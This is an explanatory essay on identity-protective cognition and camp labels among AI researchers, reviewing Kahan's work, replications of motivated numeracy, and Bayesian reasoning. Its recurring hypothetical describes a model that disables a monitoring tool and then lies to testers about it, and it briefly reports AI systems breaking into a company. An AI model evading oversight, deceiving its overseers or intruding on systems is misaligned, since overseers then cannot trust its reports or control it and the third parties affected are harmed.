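# Identity-protective cognition and camp labels among AI developers and researchers

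## What is identity-protective cognition, and who are the AI camps?

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to process evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a valued group, usually without noticing. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators developed the idea to explain why ordinary Americans disagree about dangers such as climate change, guns and nuclear power. People who build and study artificial intelligence have also split into camps, with names like "doomer", "accelerationist" and "safetyist" (someone who puts safety ahead of speed), and they often draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Identity-protective cognition might be the reason, but there are other possible explanations, some of which don't involve bias.

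Suppose a laboratory reports that in 12 of 100 test runs, its newest model switched off a monitoring tool and then told the testers it had left the tool alone. Two researchers, Ruth and Daniel, both read the figures correctly but disagree about what they mean. Ruth calls the report a warning because she thinks a model that deceives its testers now will do it more skilfully in a year. Daniel calls the result an artefact of the test because the instructions pressed the model to reach its goal at any cost and the scenario was contrived enough to pass for fiction.

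Ruth and Daniel may disagree because they had different prior beliefs. Before opening the report, Ruth thought such models probably deceive, and Daniel thought it unlikely. A prior belief is how probable a person thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence, and two people with different priors can both reason correctly and still disagree. Ruth and Daniel may also disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the 12 runs are if the model is inclined to deceive than if it is not. Priors can influence that judgment. Psychologists call it biased assimilation when people judge evidence stronger because it agrees with what they already believe. Daniel may be looking for flaws that he would have let pass in a reassuring study.

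Or the two may trust the authors differently. Daniel remembers an earlier paper of theirs that turned out to be flawed, while Ruth has worked with them and knows how careful they are. Money could also matter, since Daniel owns shares in a company that sells such models and Ruth's salary comes from a grant to study deceptive ones. An affiliation effect is any difference in experts' judgments according to their employer or field, whatever its cause.

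The remaining possible explanation is loyalty. Ruth's friends have spent years warning about this behaviour, and Daniel's have spent years making fun of the warnings. Each would lose standing with friends by agreeing with the other. If that risk affects how they weigh the report, they are engaged in motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a goal other than accuracy. Identity-protective cognition is the kind whose goal is a secure place in the group. It differs from lying because the person believes what he says. If Daniel privately found the result alarming but called it an artefact to please his friends, that would be expressive responding, which means giving the answer that shows loyalty while believing something else.

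Several of these can operate at once and reinforce one another. For example, Ruth may trust the authors partly because they are on her side. Nobody could tell from the two verdicts alone which were at work. Ruth and Daniel could learn more through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design the questions and tests.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of identity-protective cognition builds on *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. According to Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, they held that people notice dangers when doing so supports the way of life they favour. Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves, and "grid" is how far rank, sex, office or descent determines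 what a person may do.

People's values affect how they judge risks because claims about risk imply blame. Societies restrict conduct they regard as harmful and censure the people who engage in it, so a claim about danger is also a claim about whom to restrain. An individualist who likes commerce therefore has a motive to dismiss a report of industrial pollution. A person attached to hierarchy takes the same report as an accusation against those in charge, while an egalitarian who already thinks industry is unjust readily believes it.

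Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, tried to measure these outlooks in the early 1990s with survey answers from San Francisco and Oakland. His method gave each outlook its own scale, so one person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory makes no definite prediction for such a person. Kahan's group replaced the separate scales with two continuous ones, hierarchy against egalitarianism and individualism against communitarianism, so that each respondent has one position on each scale. The survey items cover topics such as discrimination, welfare and government regulation, and the evidence for their reliability comes from samples of the general US population. AI developers may well value groups that these scales would miss, such as a laboratory or an online circle.

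Kahan and his collaborators gave the name "cultural cognition" to people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) then combined the cultural theory of risk with psychological work on motivated cognition to explain the "white male effect", the well-documented pattern that white men fear various risks less than women and minorities do. The paper proposed identity-protective cognition as the explanation. Kahan's later survey of the field, *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes this as crediting or dismissing evidence according to the beliefs that prevail in one's group.

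Cultural cognition is easily confused with identity-protective cognition, but it need not do harm. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, point out that people have to accept far more science than they can understand, and that they learn whom to believe from the people around them. A group that regularly misled its members about real dangers would not last, so groups with very different values mostly converge on the same facts. For example, Americans of all outlooks get X-rays without political dispute.

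On this account, convergence breaks down when "antagonistic memes" appear, Kahan's term for contemptuous tropes that tie a position on a risk to a rival group's identity. His main example compares the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papilloma virus (HPV), both sexually transmitted infections that can cause cancer. American parents mostly heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their paediatricians, and nearly every state endorsed universal vaccination. They heard about the HPV vaccine from political news, after its manufacturer had campaigned for state mandates, and the news came with talk of a "slut shot" and of Republican "morons". Dozens of states rejected proposals to require it. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the insults were the cause, because the manufacturer had also sought fast approval for a vaccine for girls and women only, and had asked legislatures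 to make a decision that health agencies normally make.

### Why the habit can pay, and whether it pays a developer

Kahan argues that reasoning this way can be rational for the individual, a claim he calls the "expressive rationality thesis" in a discussion by the Cultural Cognition Project (2012). Nothing that an ordinary citizen believes, buys or votes for will noticeably change the climate or the siting of a nuclear waste facility. But friends, family and colleagues may read that citizen's opinions as a sign of character. Being wrong about the science therefore does the citizen almost no harm, while expressing a view the group won't tolerate may lose them friends. Habits of mind that reliably produce the group's answer are, as Kahan and colleagues put it, "individually rational, if collectively disastrous".

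They make the argument in words, but it fits into a simple inequality. Let *s* be what a person stands to lose socially by holding the unwelcome belief, *p* the probability that holding the accurate belief changes how the danger turns out, and *d* the value to that person of the change. Siding with the group pays when

*s* > *p* × *d*.

To use invented figures, suppose avoiding some harm is worth a million dollars to a voter, and the voter's opinion has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference. Accuracy is then worth a tenth of a cent, and almost any awkwardness at dinner outweighs that. "Rational" here means only that the habit serves the person's own ends, not that the belief is justified. People don't need to do this calculation, because the claim is about habits that social life rewards.

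The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected part of this early on. In an exchange Kahan describes on the Cultural Cognition Project's site, Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is largely a product of bounded rationality, meaning that people have limited mental capacity and rely on shortcuts. If he is right, careful thinkers should divide less over contested risks. Kahan answers with studies of the US public in which the people most inclined to effortful reasoning divided the most. Sunstein's view implies that technical skill should protect AI researchers from this bias, while Kahan's implies that it might just make them better at defending their side.

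The argument fits a developer at a frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable models) less well than it fits a voter. Someone who decides whether a model is safe to release, or who designs the test behind that decision, has a *p* far above one in a billion. Kahan himself limits the claim in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*. He objects to experiments that pay people for correct answers, because payment gives them a reason to be accurate that citizens don't have in ordinary political life. Developers often do have such a reason, since a wrong belief about how a model behaves can ruin a product or injure somebody.

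But *s* goes up too. A voter who changes sides on climate change risks some friendships, whereas a developer who changes sides on AI risk may also lose a job, a professional network and shares in the company. Suppose a safety lead's reading of a report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome, and the outcome is again worth a million dollars to that person. Accuracy is then worth a thousand dollars, which is a million times what it was worth to the voter but still much less than a career. If the developer cares about everyone the model could harm, *d* becomes enormous and accuracy is worth more than the career. The career can outweigh accuracy again if the developer expects a rival to build the same system anyway, because *p* shrinks. The camps also disagree about whether to expect that.

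So the argument carries over in part. It is weakest for a person with real authority over a near-term decision whose results will soon be clear. It is strongest for a junior researcher's opinion about whether AI will one day cause human extinction, because colleagues hear that opinion now and nothing will correct it in time. People may also carry habits from one kind of question to the other, but whether they do is an empirical question that can't be settled from the inequality alone.

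### The camps in late 2026

A camp is a group of people who share a stance on AI risk and recognise one another as allies. A camp label is a name for such a group, whether its members use the name themselves or opponents apply it. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development, two news organisations published guides to the camps. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts executives into those who want to slow down, those who want to speed up, those in the middle and those who have shifted. The news agency AFP's guide, which The Standard ran as *Doomers and boosters*, uses the blunter labels "doomers" and "accelerationists", with a "cautious middle" between them. Both guides mainly cover famous people, so they are a poor guide to where working researchers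 stand.

Amodei is the leading industry figure on the slow side. He left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and he has repeatedly pushed for government regulation. Critics call him a hypocrite because his company builds the systems he warns about. AFP applies the label broadly, grouping Amodei with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who led the public warnings after the release of ChatGPT; Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

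The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz want AI development to go faster, and so do Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the industry's chips, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that safety rules would burden small companies that can't absorb the cost. Broadly, they want little regulation, and Sacks prefers a light federal approach to many separate state laws. Their case is moral as well as commercial. As Prospect summarised the moral argument in an article on the rival visions of AI, the technology will save lives, so people today owe it to future generations to speed up the research.

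Each side explains the other's errors mostly by its interests. Accelerationists accuse doomers of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, while AFP notes that the accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology's success. Contempt is also easy to find. Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and his allies of a doomsday "cult". These look very much like antagonistic memes, so Kahan's condition for identity-protective cognition seems to be met in the public quarrel. That doesn't show that a researcher reading a test report is responding to these memes.

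People choose milder names for themselves. Andreessen called his 2023 statement of belief the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Amodei presents Anthropic as a safety-first firm, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls his own view cautious optimism. The New York Times puts Hassabis in the middle, with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang of Meta. This middle group is hardly a camp in the sense just given. Pichai wants rules tailored to particular uses and worries more about missing AI's benefits. Zuckerberg thinks the real danger is AI in the hands of a few companies, and Wang has co-written a strategy paper that treats superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a matter for national security deterrence.

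Some people have changed their stance. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 but had softened his view by mid-2025. In September 2026, after OpenAI's systems had broken into the AI start-up Hugging Face, he said it might be time to slow down. This latest shift could be a response to the evidence from the break-in, but it could equally be a response to the trouble his company was in. Elon Musk has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, yet he founded his own AI company and then endorsed Amodei's call.

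The camps don't divide along party lines either. Bernie Sanders, on the left, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley, on the right, wants AI companies to face liability for harm, while Trump has rejected the executives' calls to slow down. Any identities at stake are not just the familiar American ones that most research on identity-protective cognition has measured.

A scale from slow to fast also leaves out people whose main concern is harm that AI does now. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people alarmed by the immediate problems of chatbots and deepfakes from people concerned with far-future risks, and from others moved by business or national security. Concern about present harms is still active in Congress, where Senator Dick Durbin has led hearings on what chatbots do to children and has pushed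 a bill against AI-generated intimate imagery. Opponents don't always distinguish between present harms and far-future risks. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the enemies of progress, along with "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", which are largely the fields of people who work on present harms.

Some researchers reject this division into camps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI. They regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its large economic effects to take decades. In the copy on their site, AI Snake Oil, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, and they recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience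 instead. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed their warnings of existential danger for years. AFP lists him straight after the accelerationists, but it reports only his opinion about the risk, not a wish to go faster.

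## How good is the evidence that people bend data to fit their group?

The best-known evidence for identity-protective cognition comes from an experiment in which Americans had to read a small table of numbers about gun control. They tended to read it correctly when the right answer suited their politics and incorrectly when it didn't. This partisan gap was widest among the people who were best with numbers, a pattern psychologists call motivated numeracy. The experiment supports both the existence of the gap and motivated numeracy, but they are separate claims.

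Later studies have mostly replicated the partisan gap, but most haven't found motivated numeracy, in which the gap is wider among people who are better with numbers. The difference matters for AI researchers, nearly all of whom are good with numbers. But the participants in all these studies were members of the public or students, so the findings apply to researchers only by analogy.

### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

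*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tests Kahan's dispute with Sunstein. If poor understanding and quick impressions divide the public over facts that scientists can check, people who are good with numbers should agree with one another more than others do, whereas they should agree less if the cause is group loyalty.

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the study in the spring of 2013. Each answered nine word problems that measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. On average, they got 3.7 right. Kahan and colleagues combined each person's party and ideology into a single score, from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. Each participant then saw one of four versions of a problem.

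Two of the versions were about a skin cream. Participants read that medical researchers had given a new cream to one group of patients with a rash and not to another, and had counted two weeks later how many in each group had got better or worse. One version had these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

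Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

At a glance the cream seems to work. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and only 75 got worse. But that comparison leaves out the patients who went without the cream, and most of them got better too. Another tempting comparison is between the 223 who got better with the cream and the 107 who got better without it. That ignores the size of the groups, since 298 people used the cream and only 128 didn't. The right method is to work out what share of each group got better:

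With the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8%

Without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6%

Patients who used the cream were almost nine percentage points less likely to get better than those who didn't, so the right answer is that people who used it were more likely to get worse. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For the other skin-cream version, they kept the numbers and swapped the column headings, which made "better" the right answer and "worse" the tempting wrong one.

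The remaining two versions used the same numbers for a political question. A city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows were cities with and without a ban, and the columns were cities where crime rose or fell the following year. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) gives a version in which crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, and rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and 84 percent of those without one, so the data favour the ban, although the tempting answer is that the ban increases crime. Swapping the headings reversed both the right answer and the tempting one.

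Suppose a liberal Democrat sees the version that favours the ban. Her first impression is that the ban increased crime, which she doesn't want to hear, so she has a motive to look again. If she is good with numbers, she works out the proportions and finds that the ban reduced crime. If she sees the version with the headings swapped, her first impression is that the ban reduced crime. That suits her, so she stops there, with the wrong answer. A conservative Republican does the same in reverse. Someone who is bad with numbers will usually get both versions wrong, whatever their motive. If people reason this way, numeracy helps them only when the right answer is welcome, and the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagree the most.

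That is roughly what happened. The problem was hard, and 59 percent of participants got it wrong. In the skin cream version, politics made no real difference and numeracy made a large one. Among participants in the top tenth for numeracy, 75 percent answered the skin cream version correctly, but only 57 percent answered the gun control version correctly.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the partisan gap among people who got seven of the numeracy problems right and people who got three. Among the more numerate, those whose side the right answer supported were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose side it contradicted. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. Higher numeracy raised a conservative's chance of a correct answer by 21 points when the data showed that the ban had increased crime, and a liberal's by 32 points when the data showed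 that it had reduced crime. When the right answer was unwelcome, higher numeracy added only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and given the margins of error, the true benefit could have been zero.

The evidence for motivated numeracy is the 20-point difference between those gaps of 45 and 25 points. Its margin of error is 16 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36. Only about 110 participants were in the top tenth for numeracy, so each version of the problem had fewer than 30 of them, across all political persuasions. The model uses answers from the whole sample, but this is still a thin basis for a claim about skilled reasoners.

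Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a participant with average politics and average numeracy did 26 points better when the data showed that the ban had increased crime than when they showed a reduction. They suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail. If so, both prior beliefs about guns and group loyalties were affecting the answers.

### Whom people count as an expert

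People can also protect their group's view by deciding whom to believe. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), again with American adults. They described a fictional author with impressive academic credentials and showed participants a passage from his book on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. The credentials stayed the same, but some participants read that the risk was high and others read that it was low. Participants then said whether they considered the author a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

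Participants were much readier to call a scientist an expert when his position suited their group. Egalitarian and communitarian participants tended to accept him as an expert on climate change when he warned of the danger, and hierarchical and individualist participants tended to accept him when he played it down. If people count experts in this way, each group will come to think that most scientists agree with it. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman also surveyed participants' beliefs about scientific opinion and found that the groups disagreed about where most experts stood.

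This is closer than the gun-control table to the way AI researchers disagree. Ruth and Daniel might disagree about the laboratory's report because one trusts its authors more than the other does. But the study's weakness is that a low rating isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who is confident that the climate is warming has some reason, whatever her friends think, to doubt the judgement of a professor who denies it. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about studies of risk perception, where people can weigh risks and benefits differently without either of them reasoning badly. The gun-control table has one right answer, which is a large part of why so many researchers have repeated that experiment.

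### Do people misread data that offend their side?

People usually do bend data to fit their group, though how much depends on the topic and on whom the researchers compare. The best evidence is from Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They gave Kahan's numbers to 2,355 Americans, each of whom saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. The participants came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that selects its members by random sampling and so resembles the whole population more closely than a volunteer panel does. The researchers also preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they had the results, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives the desired answer.

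Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5), so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It shrank only to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what participants already believed about the topic. Kahan's gaps of 25 and 45 points were far larger, but they compared people who were well to the left or right of the average.

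The gap also appears outside the United States. Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people online, most of them British, and asked some of them whether a stricter entry policy had made recent immigrants more or less radical. Egalitarian and communitarian participants usually did better than others, but did worse when the data showed the strict policy had worked. The statistical support is weak. The p-values, which give the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if values made no difference, were 0.03 and 0.04, just under the customary limit of 0.05.

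Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, found a larger gap in two British experiments with 974 and 1,004 participants. Their table showed whether German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. They compared only people who scored unusually high or low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority, tradition and punishment. This left about 320 people in each experiment. In the second experiment, high scorers were right 64 percent of the time when the relaxed rules went with more extremism and 31 percent of the time when they went with less. Low scorers leaned the other way, at 47 and 66 percent respectively, but that difference could be due to chance. Because the comparison leaves out people in the middle, it probably overstates the gap in the British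 public as a whole.

At least one study is a clear exception. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), 1,114 people interpreted tables of data about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever conclusion the data supported, even though these were among the most bitterly political topics in the United States at the time. So a topic can divide the parties without producing a partisan gap on this task.

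The gap can also shrink a lot when people don't have to do the arithmetic themselves. In their second experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues showed participants the same problem again with percentages printed beside the numbers. The gap fell from 33 points to 2 among high scorers on the authoritarianism scale, and from 19 to 13 among low scorers. Some of that drop could come from having a second try, because every participant got the percentages and there was no control group. In the first experiment, explaining how to do the calculation had reduced the gap only slightly. They also describe an earlier study by Baker and colleagues, who made the numbers easier and found that most of the bias remained.

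Much of the gap seems to depend on people not working out the proportions. That limits what we can learn from the table experiments about AI researchers, who work with rates and percentages every day and would mostly see that 223 out of 298 is a smaller share than 107 out of 128. Their disagreements are more often about whether a test was realistic or what it implies for the next model, and calculating a percentage can't settle those questions.

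### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

Kahan's answer was yes, and the first well-known challenge to it was weak. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave nine problems each to 76 Brown University undergraduates, but could include only 55 of the students in the main analysis. They found a partisan gap, but without any prompting it was practically the same for more and less numerate students, at 25 and 26 points. They reported failing to replicate the motivated numeracy effect, but acknowledged that their sample might have been too small to detect it.

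Kahan and Ellen Peters replied in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017). In Stagnaro and colleagues' summary, Kahan and Peters argue that a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, and that the failures to replicate may have come from small convenience samples. The psychologist Mark Brandt made the case in more detail in *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a guest post on Kahan's website. He says we learn "not much" about motivated numeracy from the Brown study. He objects that only 1 percent of the students were conservative and that students probably don't vary enough in numeracy. The design also differed, since each student solved several problems and each of Kahan's participants solved only one.

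Kahan and Brandt were right about that study. The issue is statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. A partisan gap is a difference between two groups, but motivated numeracy is a difference between two such gaps. If researchers split a sample into equal halves, one more numerate and one less, and compare the partisan gap in each, the margin of error on the comparison is twice the margin on the overall gap. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a study needs four times as many people to detect a difference between the gaps that is as large as the overall gap. The study had only 55 students, so it was likely to find no effect even if one existed.

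The power objection applies less strongly to Connor and colleagues, who had 746 participants and also found no sign that the gap grew with numeracy (p = 0.72 and 0.87). But they had planned for 1,600 people and ran out of money, and they admit they might have found an effect with a larger sample. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of more than five out of seven, so it can't have separated the very skilled from the fairly skilled. Unlike Kahan's participants, theirs spent ten minutes researching medicine or immigration online before seeing the table.

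Some replications have succeeded. Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and got the same result. Connor and colleagues, who report this, say a replication by another laboratory would be more persuasive, and they list three successful ones from other groups. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 Americans on several topics, Khanna and Sood ran three studies of gun policy, and Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians on climate change. But Stagnaro and colleagues count only the Australian study as an independent success, against six failures and three mixed results.

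Researchers use the same name for different findings. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", but they found only the partisan gap, which was no wider among more numerate people. Lists of failures also need care, because the six include the study of Brown students, which had too few participants, and the COVID-19 study, which found no partisan gap for numeracy to widen. Researchers also disagree about how to classify *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). Stagnaro and colleagues put it with the mixed results. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique of Kahan's theory, lists it among the studies that didn't find the effect, and Gustafsson and colleagues cite it as support for the partisan gap.

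Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address these arguments, with twice as many participants as the original and the same numbers in the table. Before running it, they consulted one of the original authors, who agreed that AmeriSpeak was representative enough to meet the objection about samples. (Kahan's paper describes its participants only as "nationally diverse".) This was about as fair a test as Kahan could have asked for, and motivated numeracy didn't appear. Accuracy rose with numeracy at almost exactly the same rate whether the answer was welcome or not (slopes of 0.111 and 0.110).

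On gun control, Kahan's original topic, the partisan gap was 19 points among participants in the lower half for numeracy and 2 points among those in the upper half, the opposite of the pattern Kahan reported. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it rests on only about 470 people, because each of the five topics got a fifth of the sample. Roughly 550 people saw the gun-control versions in 2013. The study is therefore strong evidence against motivated numeracy as a general rule, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect on gun control alone. Taxation was the only topic where the gap was larger among more numerate participants, and that difference wasn't significant either.

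Across all five topics, numeracy made people more accurate but did not change their bias. This result fits neither Sunstein's view, which implies a smaller gap among the numerate, nor Kahan's, which implies a larger one. An AI researcher could reasonably conclude that skill with data doesn't protect against partisanship, but that there is little reason to fear it makes partisanship worse.

In the newest test, Gustafsson and colleagues found that a political topic hurt highly numerate people's accuracy more than that of the less numerate, though they didn't find that numeracy widened the partisan gap. In their first experiment, highly numerate people were right 89 percent of the time about the skin cream and 68 percent about the prayer rooms. In the second, the figures were 85 and 75 percent. People with low numeracy did no worse on the political problem than on the neutral one. The most numerate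 tenth in Kahan's study had shown a similar drop, from 75 to 57 percent. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that a political topic tempts skilled people to answer from what they already think and skip the calculation. It could also be that the less numerate had little room to do worse, because they were right less than half the time on both problems.

Besides the table, Kahan and colleagues base their case for motivated numeracy on surveys in which the Americans who understood science best were the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more selective about the evidence they credited. The failed replications don't contradict the surveys, but the surveys can't show that well-informed people are protecting an identity. Those people may have read more of what their own side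 publishes and formed firmer prior beliefs as a result.

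## How can loyalty to a group be told apart from prior beliefs?

Two people can read the same report and disagree more afterward without either reasoning badly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a belief, shows why. It also helps show where group loyalty would enter a person's reasoning and why it is so hard to detect there.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60 percent means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. When new evidence arrives,

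new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Consider Ruth and Daniel again. Before reading the laboratory's report that its model switched off a monitoring tool and misled the testers, Daniel thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is inclined to deceive, and Ruth thinks there is a 60 percent chance. Suppose they agree that the report is three times as probable if the model is inclined to deceive as if it is not, so both use a likelihood ratio of 3.

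| | Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Ruth | 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | about 82% |

The gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 57, although they gave the report the same weight and both moved towards the claim. Measured in odds, their disagreement hasn't changed, since Ruth's odds are still 13.5 times Daniel's. The change in percentage points depends on where people start. If Daniel had begun at 60 percent and Ruth at 90, the same report would have moved them to about 82 and 96, cutting the gap in half. So we can't tell whether people are biased from whether the gap between them widens or narrows.

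If people agree about the likelihood ratios, though, disagreement that comes from different priors should shrink as evidence accumulates. After three more independent reports of the same strength, Daniel would be at 90 percent and Ruth above 99 percent. When a disagreement survives a lot of shared evidence, the two sides are probably giving that evidence different weights, for reasons that still need to be explained.

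### A distrustful reader and a loyal one

Daniel might give the report less weight because he doubts the laboratory. Suppose a reliable laboratory would report this result with probability 0.6 if the model is inclined to deceive and 0.2 if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 3. An unreliable laboratory would report it with probability 0.6 either way, perhaps because it keeps adjusting the test until something alarming happens. Daniel thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that this laboratory is reliable. For him, the probability of seeing the report is

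if the claim is true: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.6

if the claim is false: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5

His likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and his belief rises from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. If he has good reasons for his low opinion of the laboratory, he has made no mistake.

Daniel's trust in the laboratory should also fall. Because he thinks the claim is improbable, he should take an alarming report as evidence that the laboratory is unreliable, and the same arithmetic lowers his trust from 25 percent to about 12. If Ruth had also started at 25 percent, her trust would fall only to about 20. Daniel will then give the laboratory's next report even less weight, which looks a lot like stubbornness but follows from Bayes' rule.

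Suppose instead that Daniel trusts the laboratory completely. His ratio should be 3, but accepting the result would mark him as a doomer to his friends. Without noticing, he talks himself into treating the report as slightly reassuring, perhaps by deciding that a model so easily caught can't be very good at scheming. His ratio falls to 0.8, and his belief drops from 10 percent to about 8. This is identity-protective cognition if he would have used a ratio of 3 when his standing with his friends was not at stake.

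An outsider sees only Daniel's final estimate of 12 or 8 percent. The fall to 8 percent looks more like loyalty, because a source that is merely uninformative can't push the ratio below 1. But a reader without any loyalty could also reach 8 percent if he believed the laboratory was deliberately misleading him. And a milder loyalty might lower the ratio from 3 to 1.2, which would leave Daniel at 12 percent, the same figure that distrust produced.

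### The identification problem

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several causes would produce the same data, so collecting more of it can't tell them apart. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that much of the research on the topic has this problem. They criticise two common experimental designs. In "outcome switching", which Kahan's gun-control experiment uses, researchers tell some participants that a study reached a conclusion they welcome, and others that the same methods led to one they don't. In "party cues", everyone gets the same information, but researchers attribute it to a friendly source for some participants and a hostile one for others.

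Both designs assign people to versions at random, so researchers can conclude that the version caused any difference in answers beyond chance. To conclude that political motivation was responsible, they also have to assume that the version affected answers only through that motivation, which is called the excludability assumption. Tappin and colleagues argue that these designs often violate it. When a liberal reads that a handgun ban increased crime, the result is unwelcome, but it also contradicts what she already believed. Someone who hears that the other party endorses a claim may want to reject it, but he may also have a low opinion of that party's honesty.

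James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019) that people who sincerely want to be accurate can still disagree about which evidence is credible. Someone who rejects a report because he distrusts climate scientists gives the same answer as someone who rejects it because his friends would disapprove of accepting it, and most studies record only the answer.

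Researchers can ask people beforehand what they believe and adjust for their answers. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the partisan gap shrank only slightly. That is evidence against prior beliefs explaining the whole gap, but it isn't decisive, because one survey question measures a prior belief crudely and any influence it misses remains in the gap. The adjustment can also remove too much, because people's prior beliefs may come from earlier motivated reasoning, as the philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre observe in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*. People may also have good reasons for their prior beliefs, and the experiments don't reveal which is the case.

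Kahan answers this difficulty using Bayes' rule, in passages that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote. He separates identity-protective cognition from confirmation bias, in which a person adjusts the likelihood ratio to fit what he already believes. In identity-protective cognition, the person's identity shapes both the prior belief and the likelihood ratio, so the prior only seems to influence the ratio. Kahan concludes that researchers should hold the evidence fixed, change what it implies for a person's standing in the group, and see whether the person gives it a different weight. If Daniel uses a ratio of 3 when his friends have no stake in the result and 0.8 when they do, his prior can't explain the difference, because it was 10 percent both times.

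Experimenters could in principle separate loyalty from prior beliefs by changing what the evidence means for the group while keeping its fit with those beliefs the same, but this is hard to do. They usually change what the evidence means for the group by changing its conclusion, which also changes how well it fits people's prior beliefs. They could instead tell a participant that his friends accept the result, but if he thinks his friends are sensible, their opinion is itself some evidence that the result is sound. A clean test would have to change how much a belief would hurt someone's standing in the group without telling them anything about whether the belief is true.

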